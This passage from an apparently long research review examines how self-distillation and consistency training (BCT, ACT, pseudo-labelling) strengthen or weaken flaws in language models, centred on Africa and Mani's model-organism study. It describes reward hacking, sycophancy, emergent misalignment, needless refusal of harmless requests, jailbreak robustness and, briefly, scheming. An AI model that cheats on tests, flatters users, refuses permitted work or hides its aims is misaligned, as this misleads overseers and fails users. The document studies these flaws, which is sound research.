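Hardening can also be partial. Yao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *CLS*, give the usual formula, which raises each probability to the power $1/\epsilon$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With $\epsilon=\tfrac12$, a 60 percent refusal rate becomes a target of 69 percent. With $\epsilon=\tfrac15$ it becomes 88 percent, and as $\epsilon$ approaches zero the target approaches a hard label. Language models use the same formula when they sample at a reduced temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. A developer who records the teacher's answers at a low temperature is therefore hardening them, perhaps without meaning to.

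So hardening the labels, selecting among several answers, and giving the teacher and student different contexts can each change a model's behaviour systematically. As an example of selection, *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) repeatedly trained a small image-and-text model on its own consensus answers, and the model's accuracy fell.

When the teacher and student see a prompt in different contexts, training moves the student towards the teacher's rate. Suppose the model needlessly refuses the borderline prompt 60 percent of the time in plain form and 10 percent of the time in disguise. Training on sampled answers to the plain form will raise the refusal rate for the disguised form towards 60 percent, but no higher. Training on hard labels would push it towards 100 percent.

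This helps to explain the failure on CIFAR-10. Arazo and colleagues used soft labels, which would have changed little by themselves. But they also added a loss term that pushes each prediction towards a single class, because the network might otherwise get stuck for lack of guidance. In their version with mixup and true labels, raising the weight of this term from 0.1 to 0.4 cut the error from 23.50 to 13.68 percent, but raising it to 2 increased the error to 25.92 percent.

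Hardening can help because it also removes errors. A harmless prompt that the model refuses 20 percent of the time gets an answer as its hard label, so the refusals disappear. For a mix of prompts, the effect depends on which side of 50 percent each prompt's refusal rate falls. If the model refuses half of its harmless prompts 60 percent of the time and the other half 20 percent, hardening raises the average refusal rate from 40 to 50 percent.

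*Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026) explains a parallel in speech recognition to the slow uptake of rare errors that Li and colleagues found under reverse KL. When a pseudo-label contains a wrong word, ordinary fine-tuning pushes the student towards that word every time. If the student instead writes several transcripts and earns a reward for matching the pseudo-label, training reinforces the wrong word only when one of those transcripts contains it. The paper calls this "self-limiting rather than self-correcting". Self-distillation benefits less from this protection, which relies on the student and teacher being different models that tend to make different mistakes.

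### How a student can correct its teacher

Pseudo-labelling often produces a student that is more accurate than the teacher whose labels it learned from. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) proves that this must happen under certain conditions.

Their proof concerns classification, where each input $x$ has one correct class. Let $B(x)$ be the set of altered versions of $x$, such as a photograph after cropping and small changes to its pixels. Two inputs are neighbours if their sets of altered versions overlap, and $N(V)$ is the set of all neighbours of inputs in a group $V$. The conditions are:

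- **Expansion.** Every small group of inputs in a class has a neighbourhood at least $c$ times its own size. If $P_i$ measures shares of class $i$, then $P_i(N(V))\ge\min\{c\,P_i(V),1\}$ for every group $V$ with $P_i(V)\le a$.
- **Separation.** Altering an input rarely changes its correct class. Formally, the share of inputs with an altered version in another class is below a small number $\mu$.
- **A decent teacher.** The teacher mislabels less than a third of every class. Expansion has to hold for groups up to the size of its worst error rate, with $c$ greater than 3.

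The student's training objective penalises disagreement with the pseudo-labels, and also inconsistency, the share of inputs for which the student $G$ gives some altered version a different label:

$$R_B(G)=\Pr\big[\text{there is an } x'\in B(x)\text{ with }G(x')\neq G(x)\big].$$

Wei and colleagues prove that the student with the lowest possible loss satisfies

$$\mathrm{Err}(\text{student})\le\frac{2}{c-1}\,\mathrm{Err}(\text{teacher})+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu,$$

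where $c$ is the expansion factor or one divided by the teacher's worst error rate in any class, whichever is smaller. For a teacher that is wrong on 10 percent of every class, with an expansion factor of 6 and $\mu$ at 0.1 percent, the student's error is at most 4.24 percent. If the expansion factor is only 3.1, the first term alone is 9.5 percent, and the guarantee is worth almost nothing.

The proof uses a counting argument. Suppose the teacher wrongly refuses 10 harmless prompts that have 50 correctly answered neighbours, and consistency forces the student to treat all 60 alike. Refusing them all would contradict 50 pseudo-labels, while answering them all would contradict only 10, so answering gives the lower loss. The student improves on its teacher by contradicting the 10 wrong labels, which a student that matches every label can't do.

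The condition on the teacher roughly fits the CIFAR-10 results. A network trained on 500 labels was wrong on 44 percent of images, too many for the theorem to apply, and pseudo-labels made it worse. One trained on 4,000 labels was wrong on 19 percent, and pseudo-labels improved it. The match may be partly coincidental, since the theorem concerns the worst class and an ideal student. With mixup and extra true labels, the first network recovered from its poor start, so the condition is not necessary for success.

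### Random noise in the labels

*Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (Das and Sanghavi, 2023) studies a different kind of correction. A teacher learns from labels with random errors, and a student with the same design learns from the teacher's predictions, or from a mixture of those predictions and the original labels.

For linear regression they split the teacher's expected squared error in two. The variance is the part that comes from the particular random errors in the labels, and would come out differently with other random errors. The squared bias is the part that remains however the random errors fall. It arises because the teacher's training shrinks its estimates towards zero to avoid overfitting. Let $\kappa$ measure the strength of this shrinkage for one feature of the data. In a student that learns only from the teacher's predictions,

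$$\text{variance is multiplied by }\frac{1}{(1+\kappa)^2},\qquad\text{squared bias by }\Big(1+\frac{1}{1+\kappa}\Big)^2.$$

With $\kappa=1$, the variance falls to a quarter and the squared bias grows by a factor of 2.25. Whether training reduces the total error therefore depends on how much of the teacher's error was variance and how much was squared bias. The total drops by 35 percent if 80 percent of the teacher's error was variance, but rises by 85 percent if 80 percent was squared bias.

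Das and Sanghavi also prove that, in one setting of two-class classification with randomly flipped labels, the student classifies every example correctly if between 37.5 and 46.1 percent of the labels are flipped. With 40 percent flipped, the teacher is right about only 60 percent of the examples, because it reproduces every flipped label. But it gives the flipped labels less confidence than the correct ones, because the other examples of the same class shift its predictions towards the correct label. The soft labels pass this lower confidence on to the student, and the same effect then shifts the student's predictions far enough to make them correct. If the teacher had passed on hard labels, they would have been the same corrupted labels it was trained on, and the student would have learned nothing new.

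This proof assumes that labels are flipped at random and that all examples of a class are equally similar to each other. In experiments on photographs, Das and Sanghavi tried more realistic errors, such as mislabelling only between similar classes or between classes that the teacher tended to confuse. The teacher's predictions remained useful at high levels of noise. But the images to mislabel were still chosen at random, so a mislabelled shark was surrounded by correctly labelled sharks.

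### Random and systematic errors

Both kinds of correction work roughly like a vote among similar examples. Suppose a model responds to 11 similar harmless prompts and has a 20 percent chance of wrongly refusing each. If the errors are independent, a majority of the 11 responses will be refusals only about 1.2 percent of the time. If the errors have a single cause, such as the model reading "coke" as the drug in every wording, all 11 responses are wrong or none are, and the majority is wrong 20 percent of the time.

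Mixed cases fall in between. Say there is a 10 percent chance that all 11 prompts fail together, and independent errors raise each prompt's total error rate to 20 percent. The majority is then wrong just over 10 percent of the time, because voting removes nearly all the independent error but none of the shared error.

*Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes that a student trained to match its teacher's outputs can inherit persistent errors even if data is abundant. The error rate of pseudo-labels is also a poor guide to the damage they will do. *SIMIT* (2026) points out that wrong labels scattered independently of the input leave the best solution unchanged, up to substantial rates of noise, whereas wrong labels that coincide with the model's existing failures reinforce them. It therefore measures both how many labels are wrong and how far they overlap with the model's existing errors. When a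 model labels its own training data, this overlap is nearly complete at the start.

Self-training can also make an existing systematic error larger. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, analyse linear regression with more parameters than training examples. Each student trains on noise-free predictions from its teacher for a fresh set of inputs. With twice as many parameters as examples, one round of self-training halves the error left by noise in the original labels. But the student also loses more of the true pattern than its teacher did. The loss depends on $s$, the variance of the data along the feature that carries the pattern, relative to other directions:

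| | Error from lost pattern, teacher | Error from lost pattern, student |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature ($s=9$) | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| Weaker feature ($s=3$) | 6.3% | 19.1% |

The percentages are shares of the error of a model that has learned nothing. Wu and colleagues find that self-training therefore helps at first, while noise is the larger problem, but does harm if it continues too long. If there are at least as many examples as parameters, the student reproduces the teacher. A similar effect in a language model might erase rare exceptions to a refusal rule before the rule itself, but the proof covers only linear models.

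### Which conditions hold for language models

The teacher is often good enough on average. Before consistency training, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to answer only about a tenth of XSTest's harmless questions, far fewer than a third. But a model can do well on average and still be nearly always wrong on some groups of prompts. The requests in *Blind Refusal* may be such a group, since models refused about three quarters of them. If those refusals are errors, a vote among similar prompts would make things worse. Even if the errors were independent, a majority of 11 responses would be wrong about 97 percent of the time.

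Separation is doubtful for refusals, at least if neighbours are prompts with similar wording. Changing one word of a request can turn a harmless question into a dangerous one, whereas cropping a photograph of a dog almost never makes it look like a cat. XSTest's unsafe counterparts rely on such small changes in wording. A student that had to treat similarly worded prompts alike would either refuse too much or answer too much. Separation is more likely to hold if neighbours are a request and its disguised versions. A request for a phishing script should get the same response with or without a screenplay around it, because the developer designed the disguise to leave the right response unchanged.

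BCT fails the expansion condition because it pairs each plain prompt only with its own disguised versions. The plain question about buying coke and its disguised versions therefore have no neighbours outside their own group, which gives an expansion factor of 1, while the theorem requires more than 3. The model may answer some of the disguised versions correctly, but BCT takes every target from the plain version, so these correct answers can't offset the wrong one. The student might still learn from questions about lemonade that questions about coke are harmless, since the same weights handle both. However, the loss doesn't require this, and training on the recorded refusal works against it.

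There is good evidence that a model's errors are not independent, though it comes from questions with known answers rather than refusals. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, asked models the same question eight times and measured how often two of a model's wrong answers matched. On difficult science questions with three wrong options each, evenly scattered errors would match a third of the time. For two Qwen3 models, wrong answers matched 61 and 65 percent of the time when the models answered directly, and 74 and 77 percent when the same weights reasoned first. Reasoning made the models wrong less often but made their remaining errors more systematic.

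Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, studied why a model's samples agree on a wrong answer. They simulated independent samples, giving each question its own fixed pattern of likely wrong answers. This pattern accounted for practically all the agreement in five open-weight models. For GPT-4.1, it accounted for 81 to 93 percent on the science questions and 59 to 78 percent on competition mathematics. On this evidence, the samples are mostly independent but cluster around the wrong answer, so drawing more of them from the same model only identifies its most common wrong answer more precisely.

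This suggests that self-distillation can remove a language model's occasional mistakes, such as a refusal that appears in one sample out of five, if training averages over many samples or similar prompts. It can't remove a misconception this way. A judge model that always prefers the longer of two answers will give the wrong verdict on every pair where the shorter answer is better, so averaging over samples or similar pairs won't correct the error.

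One remedy is to take labels from a second model. Yao and colleagues train two image networks together from different random starting weights and let each learn from the other's confident labels, because their errors differ. But language models' errors can be similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Tan and colleagues found that one model consistently shared only 9.6 percent of another's self-consistent errors. The 87 percent figure seems compatible with this because it counts only models that had already got the question wrong, and a second model is useful mainly because it often gets right what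 the first got wrong. It helps most if it is better than the teacher on the prompts being labelled, and adding more models that share the teacher's misconception can make the labels worse.

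## Why training for consistency strengthens some flaws and weakens others

If self-distillation removes a model's occasional mistakes but keeps the ones it makes every time, some flaws should shrink while others persist or grow. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested seven kinds of consistency training on 108 *model organisms*, models that researchers train to have a known flaw so that they can study it. Some flaws became rarer and sycophancy became more common, but the reason for this is much less clear.

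In its research agenda, AISI suggests that consistency training could help with tasks where correct answers are hard to obtain, such as advising on the design of a long experiment. It adds that some methods could lead to misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developers intend, and that it would ideally identify those methods in advance.

### How the study worked

Most of the runs had three phases:

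1. Fine-tune an open model on examples of a flaw.
2. Have the flawed model answer new prompts, and use a consistency method to turn its answers into pseudo-labels.
3. Fine-tune the flawed model on those pseudo-labels, then measure the flaw again.

In one example, Llama-3.1-8B cheats on about 76 percent of test tasks after the first phase. It then writes three answers to each of 500 new prompts. The method keeps one answer per prompt, and the model trains on these 500 answers without anyone checking them for cheating.

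The first five of these methods generate labels in this way, while the last two train directly on pairs of prompts:

- *Self-confidence* samples three answers and keeps the one to which the model gives the highest average log-probability per token.
- *Diverse decoding* produces three answers by different procedures and keeps the one that a separate ranking model scores highest.
- *Multi-view consistency* asks for the answer in three formats and keeps the standard one only if at least one other agrees with it.
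- *Self-refinement* has the model write a draft and then improve it.
- *Self-rewarding* has the model grade its own answer from 0 to 5, and puts the grade in front of the answer.
- *BCT* trains the model to respond to an altered prompt as it responds to the plain one.
- *Activation consistency training* (ACT) does the same for the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output.

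Irpan and colleagues introduced ACT. If $h_{t,l}(x)$ stands for the activations at token $t$ and layer $l$, and $\theta_0$ for the weights before training, ACT minimises the average of

$$\big\|h_{t,l}^{\theta}(\tilde{x})-h_{t,l}^{\theta_0}(x)\big\|^2$$

over all layers and over the closing tokens that the two prompts share. It never trains on an answer.

One of the four flaws was *reward hacking*. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define this for systems that learn by maximising a reward which only approximates what their designers want. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true reward that a way of behaving $\pi$ earns on average, and $\tilde{J}(\pi)$ the approximate one. Hacking is possible if some change from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ gives

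$$\tilde{J}(\pi')>\tilde{J}(\pi)\quad\text{but}\quad J(\pi')<J(\pi).$$

In a typical case of cheating, a program recognises its tests and returns the expected outputs without solving the problem. Africa and Mani's models imitated written examples of cheating and never earned a reward. The researchers then gave them 24 tasks with loopholes, such as a leaked password or a choice between graders.

*Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that follows from narrow training. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, 20 percent of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model never did. Africa and Mani used risky financial advice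 instead of insecure code. They had GPT-4o rate answers to 56 open questions on a scale from 0 to 100 and counted coherent answers that scored below 30 as misaligned.

Models learned sycophancy from about 20 problems on greatest common divisors, in which the model confirmed a user's correct answer. They went on to confirm wrong answers too. For the remaining flaw, a *spurious correlation*, models learned from restaurant reviews in which the word "ambiance" went with a good rating, then rated reviews in which the word had no such link.

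The seven models were Llama-3.1-8B and 70B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, plus Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and GPT-OSS-20B. A base model has only learned to predict text, and instruction tuning trains it further to follow instructions. Each combination had five runs with different random seeds on the smaller models and one run on the 70B models. Africa and Mani report 602 runs in total, but their results tables add up to 682 because the tables include 160 runs of ACT and BCT rather than 80.

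### Results by flaw

The table gives the share of responses with each flaw after the first phase, and the average change in percentage points for models of up to 20 billion parameters.

| Flaw | Starting rate | Label methods | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +4.1 | +18.8 | +10.0 |
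| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |

Results varied widely between runs. Diverse decoding reduced reward hacking by 27.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 28.6. Africa and Mani therefore prefer to count the runs in which a flaw became rarer. Across all methods and model sizes, reward hacking became rarer in 63 percent of runs, emergent misalignment in 72 percent, spurious correlations in 50 percent and sycophancy in 25 percent.

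The reward-hacking figure depends heavily on ACT and BCT. Without them and the 70B models, hacking fell in 72 of 125 runs, and coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. Sycophancy fell in only 30 of 124 such runs, which is very unlikely to be chance. But this count groups runs with no change with those that rose, and a model that already agreed with nearly every wrong answer had little room to get worse. The runs also come from only five small models, so they are less independent than the statistical tests assume.

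Under the label methods, nearly all of the average rise in sycophancy comes from one model, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which became 19.8 points more sycophantic. The average rise across all five models was 4.1 points, so the other four rose by only about 0.2 points on average. The 10.0-point rise under BCT is not statistically significant, and Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) keep this caveat when they summarise the study in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*.

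A bigger problem with the ACT and BCT results is that the training may have badly damaged the models. On MMLU, where guessing would score 25 percent, models averaged 28 percent after ACT and 26 percent after BCT, against about 52 percent after the label methods. Africa and Mani describe this as trading capability for safety. Their capability tables are inconsistent (one lists Mistral-7B at 25 percent over 100 runs of the label methods), so the real gap is uncertain. But severe damage alone could produce much of the pattern. A badly damaged model would be too incompetent to exploit many loopholes, and GPT-4o would discard its incoherent answers before counting the misaligned ones. It would also often fail to correct a wrong greatest common divisor, which would probably count as sycophancy because the judge could choose only between "agreed" and "corrected".

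Neither method necessarily does such damage. When Gupta and colleagues applied both to two ordinary instruction-tuned models, accuracy on questions without a hint fell by at most five points on their main test. The damage may come from how Africa and Mani compared the prompts. Their main text describes BCT as training on recorded answers, but their appendix describes it as matching next-token probabilities over the overlapping ends of the two prompts. In their sycophancy example, the plain prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, while the altered one proposes 14 and ends by asking if that is right, so the two share no closing words. If the training compared positions that held different words, it would have taught the model to make bad predictions.

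These measurements all concern the flaw that had been put in deliberately. The researchers also ran StrongREJECT, on which higher scores mean more harmful answers. The average score rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 after it, with an increase in 489 of 494 runs. In one passage of the appendix, Africa and Mani mistakenly treat higher scores as safer and call the change an improvement, but they interpret the scores correctly in the main text and a figure caption. In 46.5 percent of runs, the original flaw became rarer while harmful compliance went up, so a developer who measured only reward hacking would have seen an improvement in many of those runs.

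It is less clear that the training weakened refusals. Several of the models are base models, which have had little or no training to refuse anything, so a score of 0.003 is suspiciously good. Perhaps the narrow fine-tuning in the first phase left them unable to give a useful answer to most requests, harmful or not. If so, part of the rise in the score would come from the models regaining that ability.

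### Choosing the best-scored answer

Africa and Mani began with a theory about methods that pick one of several answers. Suppose a model writes $k$ independent answers to a prompt, the method gives each answer $Y$ a score $S(Y)$, and it keeps the answer with the highest score, $Y^*$. Let $M(Y)$ be 1 if an answer shows the flaw and 0 if it doesn't, and let

$$\eta(s)=\Pr[M(Y)=1\mid S(Y)=s]$$

be the chance that an answer with score $s$ is flawed. They prove that if $\eta$ never decreases as the score goes up, then

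$$\Pr[M(Y^*)=1]\ge\Pr[M(Y)=1],$$

and the left side can only stay the same or grow as $k$ increases. If $\eta$ never increases with the score, choosing the best answer makes the flaw rarer or leaves it unchanged.

To prove this, let $F(t)$ be the chance that one answer scores $t$ or less. The chance that all $k$ answers do so is $F(t)^k$, which is no larger than $F(t)$, so the best of $k$ scores tends to be higher than a single score. Given the winner's score, the losers' scores don't change the chance that the winner is flawed, so that chance is $\eta$ at the winner's score. Since $\eta$ rises with the score, its average is higher for the best of $k$ answers than for a single answer.

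Suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and that 60 percent of the high-scoring answers are sycophantic but only 20 percent of the low-scoring ones are. A random answer is then sycophantic 40 percent of the time. If we sample three answers and pick the one with the highest score, it will be a low-scoring answer only when all three are, which happens one time in eight. The chosen answer is therefore sycophantic $\tfrac78\times60+\tfrac18\times20=55$ percent of the time. If we swap the two rates, so that sycophancy is more common among low-scoring answers, the chosen answer is sycophantic only 25 percent of the time.

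Africa and Mani word the proposition as "if and only if", but they prove only that a steady slope is enough for amplification. A curve that rises and then falls could also lead to it. The result also covers only the labels, and a student trained on them may behave differently on other prompts.

To test the theory, they sorted answers into ten groups by score and measured how often each group showed the flaw. Most of the curves were nearly flat. For diverse decoding on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the rate of reward hacking ranged only from 47 to 56 percent across the groups, so choosing answers by score could change the rate in the labels by less than nine points. Flaw rates often changed much more after training.

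The clearest exception was reward hacking in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the best-scored answers showed less hacking than the worst-scored ones. Africa and Mani at one point read this pattern as a sign of amplification, apparently because they number the groups in their graph from highest score to lowest. By their own proposition, however, the pattern predicts less hacking, and diverse decoding did reduce hacking in that model by 36.7 points.

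They also varied $k$ from 1 to 16 on Llama-3.1-8B. When $k$ is 1, there is nothing to choose between, yet reward hacking still fell by 17.1 percent with self-confidence and by 22.0 percent with self-rewarding, about as much as with any larger $k$. These must be relative changes, because the starting rate was 22.78 percent and reward hacking fell by 39 percent in a companion experiment with the same baseline. The test was probably small, because a rate of 22.78 percent fits 41 hacks in 180 responses and nearly all the changes for different $k$ are multiples of 1/41. The results for the best and worst values of $k$ may therefore differ by only a handful of responses.

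### Distribution shift and a greedy control

With so little sign that selection mattered, Africa and Mani turned to the difference between the labels as a whole and the model's ordinary answers. They call this *distribution shift*. If $Q(\cdot|x)$ gives the probabilities of the labels for prompt $x$, and $P_\theta(\cdot|x)$ those of the model's ordinary answers, the shift is

$$\Delta_{\text{dist}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot|x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot|x)\big)\big].$$

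A method can cause such a shift without choosing between answers, for instance by sampling at a lower temperature or asking the model to improve a draft.

An experiment that replaced some of the labels for Llama-3.1-8B with another model's supports this. When half the labels came from a different 8B version of Llama, the reduction in reward hacking grew from 19.5 to 39.0 percent. When half came from the much stronger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the reduction shrank from 24.9 to 2.4 percent. The source of the labels evidently matters, and a better model doesn't necessarily give better labels. The two starting figures should be equal, since neither involves any replacement, so gaps of about five points are probably noise.

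Distribution shift is only a partial explanation, though. KL divergence is never negative, so a developer can't tell from its size whether a flaw will grow or shrink. Africa and Mani also didn't test whether methods with a larger shift changed the flaws more.

Africa and Mani ran a control called *greedy self-training*, in which the model writes one answer per prompt, always taking the most probable token, and trains on it with no scoring or filtering. Over 20 runs per flaw on four models, reward hacking fell by an average of 7.1 points, emergent misalignment by 0.8 and sycophancy by 0.7. They conclude from this that training on self-generated answers is enough to reduce some flaws, while scoring and selection cause sycophancy to grow.

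The control did about as well on reward hacking as self-confidence, multi-view consistency and self-rewarding. Diverse decoding, which had the largest effect of the label methods, reduced hacking by 28.9 points more than the control on the same models, so simple self-training can't account for its effect.

Sycophancy fits the explanation worse. The control, which always takes the most probable token, also shifts the model considerably, so it should probably have increased sycophancy if shift were the main cause of every change, but it didn't. Selection doesn't explain the results much better. Only self-confidence and diverse decoding choose among answers, and sycophancy rose by 4.2 points with self-confidence but fell by 1.7 with diverse decoding. The largest rises among the label methods came from self-refinement (7.8 points) and self-rewarding (6.0), neither of which chooses among answers.

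Multi-view consistency offers the cleanest comparison, since it also takes the most probable token at each step. It uses the same kind of labels as the control but drops answers that the model contradicted in both other formats. On the same models, it left sycophancy 7.2 points higher than the control did ($p=0.042$). This would be expected if filtering for agreement keeps a model's most regular errors, as confidence thresholds do for image networks. But with five label methods to compare, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about one time in five.

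In another control, a separately trained reward model picked the best of several answers. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, so selection by an outside model doesn't prevent the problem. But the average rise was only 1.5 points, and sycophancy had fallen in only 6 of 20 runs under greedy self-training. The two controls seem less different when compared by the number of runs in which sycophancy fell than by their averages.

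### Stable and brittle flaws

Africa and Mani's broader hypothesis is that consistency training strengthens stable flaws and weakens brittle ones. A flaw is stable if the model keeps showing it when someone rewords the prompt or samples another answer, and brittle if it comes and goes. On this view, sycophancy is stable because agreeing with the user is a simple strategy that works everywhere, while reward hacking is brittle because each hack is specific to a particular task. The two flaws were about equally common before consistency training, which is evidence against the simpler theory that common flaws grow and rare ones shrink.

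The direct evidence comes from comparing the labels that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct produced for the same prompts. The KL divergence between the two models was about ten times as high for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of agreement and praise, whereas reward hacks varied widely.

This comparison measures how much two models differ, but the hypothesis is about how one model behaves when its prompt or sampling changes. The tasks also differ, and even unflawed answers about greatest common divisors are bound to resemble each other more than answers to a mixture of coding and writing tasks. To separate the flaw's effect from the task's, Africa and Mani would have to measure the same divergence for honest answers.

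Emergent misalignment is also hard to classify. Betley and colleagues describe it as diffuse and without a goal, which sounds brittle. Africa and Mani define it in their appendix as coherent and goal-directed, but class it as brittle after finding that it shrinks. If a flaw's class depends on the result, no result can count against the hypothesis. A fair test would measure a flaw's stability before training and use it to predict whether training will strengthen or weaken the flaw.

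In the 70B models, reward hacking increased in all ten runs, by 23.0 points on average, whereas it fell in most runs with smaller models. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack more coherently, which would make the flaw stable. But emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues found to be more common in more capable models, fell in all ten of its runs, by 22.2 points. If greater coherence explains the increase in hacking, it is unclear why it didn't also stabilise emergent misalignment. The evidence for the reversal is weak because each flaw was tested with only one seed and two models.

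Instruction tuning seemed to matter a lot for sycophancy. Under the label methods, the rate fell by 0.2 points in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but rose by 19.8 points in the base version. Africa and Mani attribute strong protection to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses that people prefer. The comparison can't isolate RLHF, because instruction-tuned models usually also train on written example answers. *Don't Blame the Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy in three families of open models mainly to pre-training and training on example answers, with preference training in a secondary role, but it doesn't address what protects a model that later trains on its own output.

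Base models may not be vulnerable in general. Judging by their names, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 are base models too, but the average rise across these two and GPT-OSS-20B was only about 0.3 points. Diverse decoding reduced sycophancy by 9 points in Gemma and 11 in Mistral. Something particular to Llama-3.1-8B may explain its large rise.

The effect of consistency training on a flaw can depend as much on the training method as on the flaw itself. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma-3-27B-IT responds when a user rejects its answers up to 20 times in a row, which tends to elicit text resembling distress. BCT nearly eliminated such text, while ACT and two other methods that match internal states made it more common than before training. Since the model and the flaw were the same in each case, the flaw's stability can't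 by itself determine whether training strengthens or weakens it.

All four flaws in Africa and Mani's study are artificial, and some are shallow. About 20 arithmetic problems were enough to create the sycophancy. A flaw created by a short round of fine-tuning may be unusually easy to remove with another, so the falls in reward hacking and emergent misalignment may overstate how much consistency training weakens flaws that arise in ordinary development. The study also measured only how often the flaws appeared, not whether they became harder to detect or remove, so its earlier title, *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*, fits the evidence better than the word "entrench".

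### Why Irpan and colleagues found the opposite

Irpan and colleagues found that BCT and ACT made ordinary models less sycophantic. Africa and Mani attribute the difference between that result and their own to the teacher, because an ordinary model usually answers a plain prompt without sycophancy, whereas their models were sycophantic from the start.

The principle is sound, and Gautam and colleagues provide a case that fits it. They took three models that had learned to misbehave mainly when an instruction was present, and used BCT to make them respond with the instruction as they did without it. Misbehaviour under the instruction dropped to nearly zero. These flaws were also artificial, but the teacher's answers without the instruction were almost always good.

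The principle is harder to apply to Africa and Mani's sycophancy runs. Their example of a plain prompt asks for a greatest common divisor and contains no opinion for the model to agree with, so the answer may be wrong but can't be sycophantic. Training on such answers should teach a model to do the calculation whatever answer the user proposes. Damage from the training would explain the rise in sycophancy at least as well, and the MMLU scores give some reason to suspect it. Repeating the experiment with a version of BCT that doesn't lower MMLU scores would help to decide between the two explanations.

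Africa and Mani advise developers to deal with stable flaws such as sycophancy before consistency training, and not to assume that choosing from more candidates is safer. They also recommend searching for failures again after the training, especially when the model's size changes. This last recommendation has the best support because it doesn't depend on knowing why a flaw grows. The StrongREJECT and MMLU results suggest that developers should search for more than the flaw they set out to fix. The study did not cover scheming, in which a model conceals its aims from its developers. Africa and Mani expect scheming to be a coherent flaw, and if their hypothesis is right, consistency training could make it more common.

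## Over-refusal: copied from the teacher or produced by the training

When a model refuses harmless requests after self-distillation, it may have copied the refusals from its teacher, or the teacher may have refused only harmful requests and the student applied those refusals too broadly. XSTest can give the same score in both cases, but correcting the teacher's answers removes the refusals only if they were copied.

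A developer can partly separate refusals copied from the teacher from those produced by the training by running XSTest both before and after training. XSTest's questions are not disguised, so the model's response before training is also the teacher's response. If the model refuses $T$ of the harmless questions before training and $S$ afterwards, at most $T$ of the later refusals can be copied from the teacher, so at least $S-T$ are new errors.

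### Safety instructions in Llama 2

An early case of copying comes from *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which used context distillation to make Meta's models safer. The teacher received a short added safety instruction, such as one describing it as a safe and responsible assistant.

When the researchers used this method on ordinary requests for help, the model's answers got worse and it refused more harmless requests. This was probably because the instruction made the teacher overcautious and training carried that caution into conversations without it. They therefore used the method only on adversarial prompts, which people write to draw out harmful answers.

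Even on adversarial prompts, some of the teacher's answers were poor. If the model already had a good answer, the instruction could make it vaguer and fill it with generic concerns. The researchers therefore scored the original and distilled answers with a safety reward model, which is trained on human judgments to rate how safe an answer is. They kept the distilled answer only if it scored higher.

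This filter compares two answers without needing a correct answer as a reference. But refusals are rarely unsafe, so a model that rates only safety is poorly suited to catching needless ones. Restricting the method to adversarial prompts probably did more than the filter to prevent refusals of harmless requests.

### Training only on correct refusals

In Irpan and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, every target was a correct refusal. The students became much safer, but some also refused more harmless requests. The table gives percentages for the two largest current-generation models in the study. The attacks are disguised requests from ClearHarm, a collection of clearly harmful requests. The harmless prompts come from WildJailbreak and look like jailbreaks.

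| Model and training | Attacks that succeeded | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | 67.8 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT | 52.2 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT | 2.9 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B, untrained | 76.4 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B, ACT | 56.3 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, BCT | 11.0 | 93.0 | 89.4 |

The test sets were small, with 86 harmless prompts from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak. On XSTest, Gemini refused 9 prompts before BCT and 19 after it, so at least 10 of the 19 refusals were new. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the two answer rates overlap slightly (82.6 to 95.3 percent before training and 68.6 to 86.0 after). But both versions of the model were tested on the same prompts, so comparing the results prompt by prompt would be more sensitive. If 10 answers turned into refusals and no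 refusals turned into answers, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 500 tries. If 15 answers turned into refusals and 5 refusals turned into answers, it would occur about once in 24.

The WildJailbreak result is too large to be due to chance, but its cause is less certain. These prompts are disguised, and BCT teaches the student to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one. If the original Gemini model would also have refused some of the plain requests, the student may be refusing the disguised versions because it learned to treat the two alike. Giving the original model each harmless prompt without its disguise would test this.

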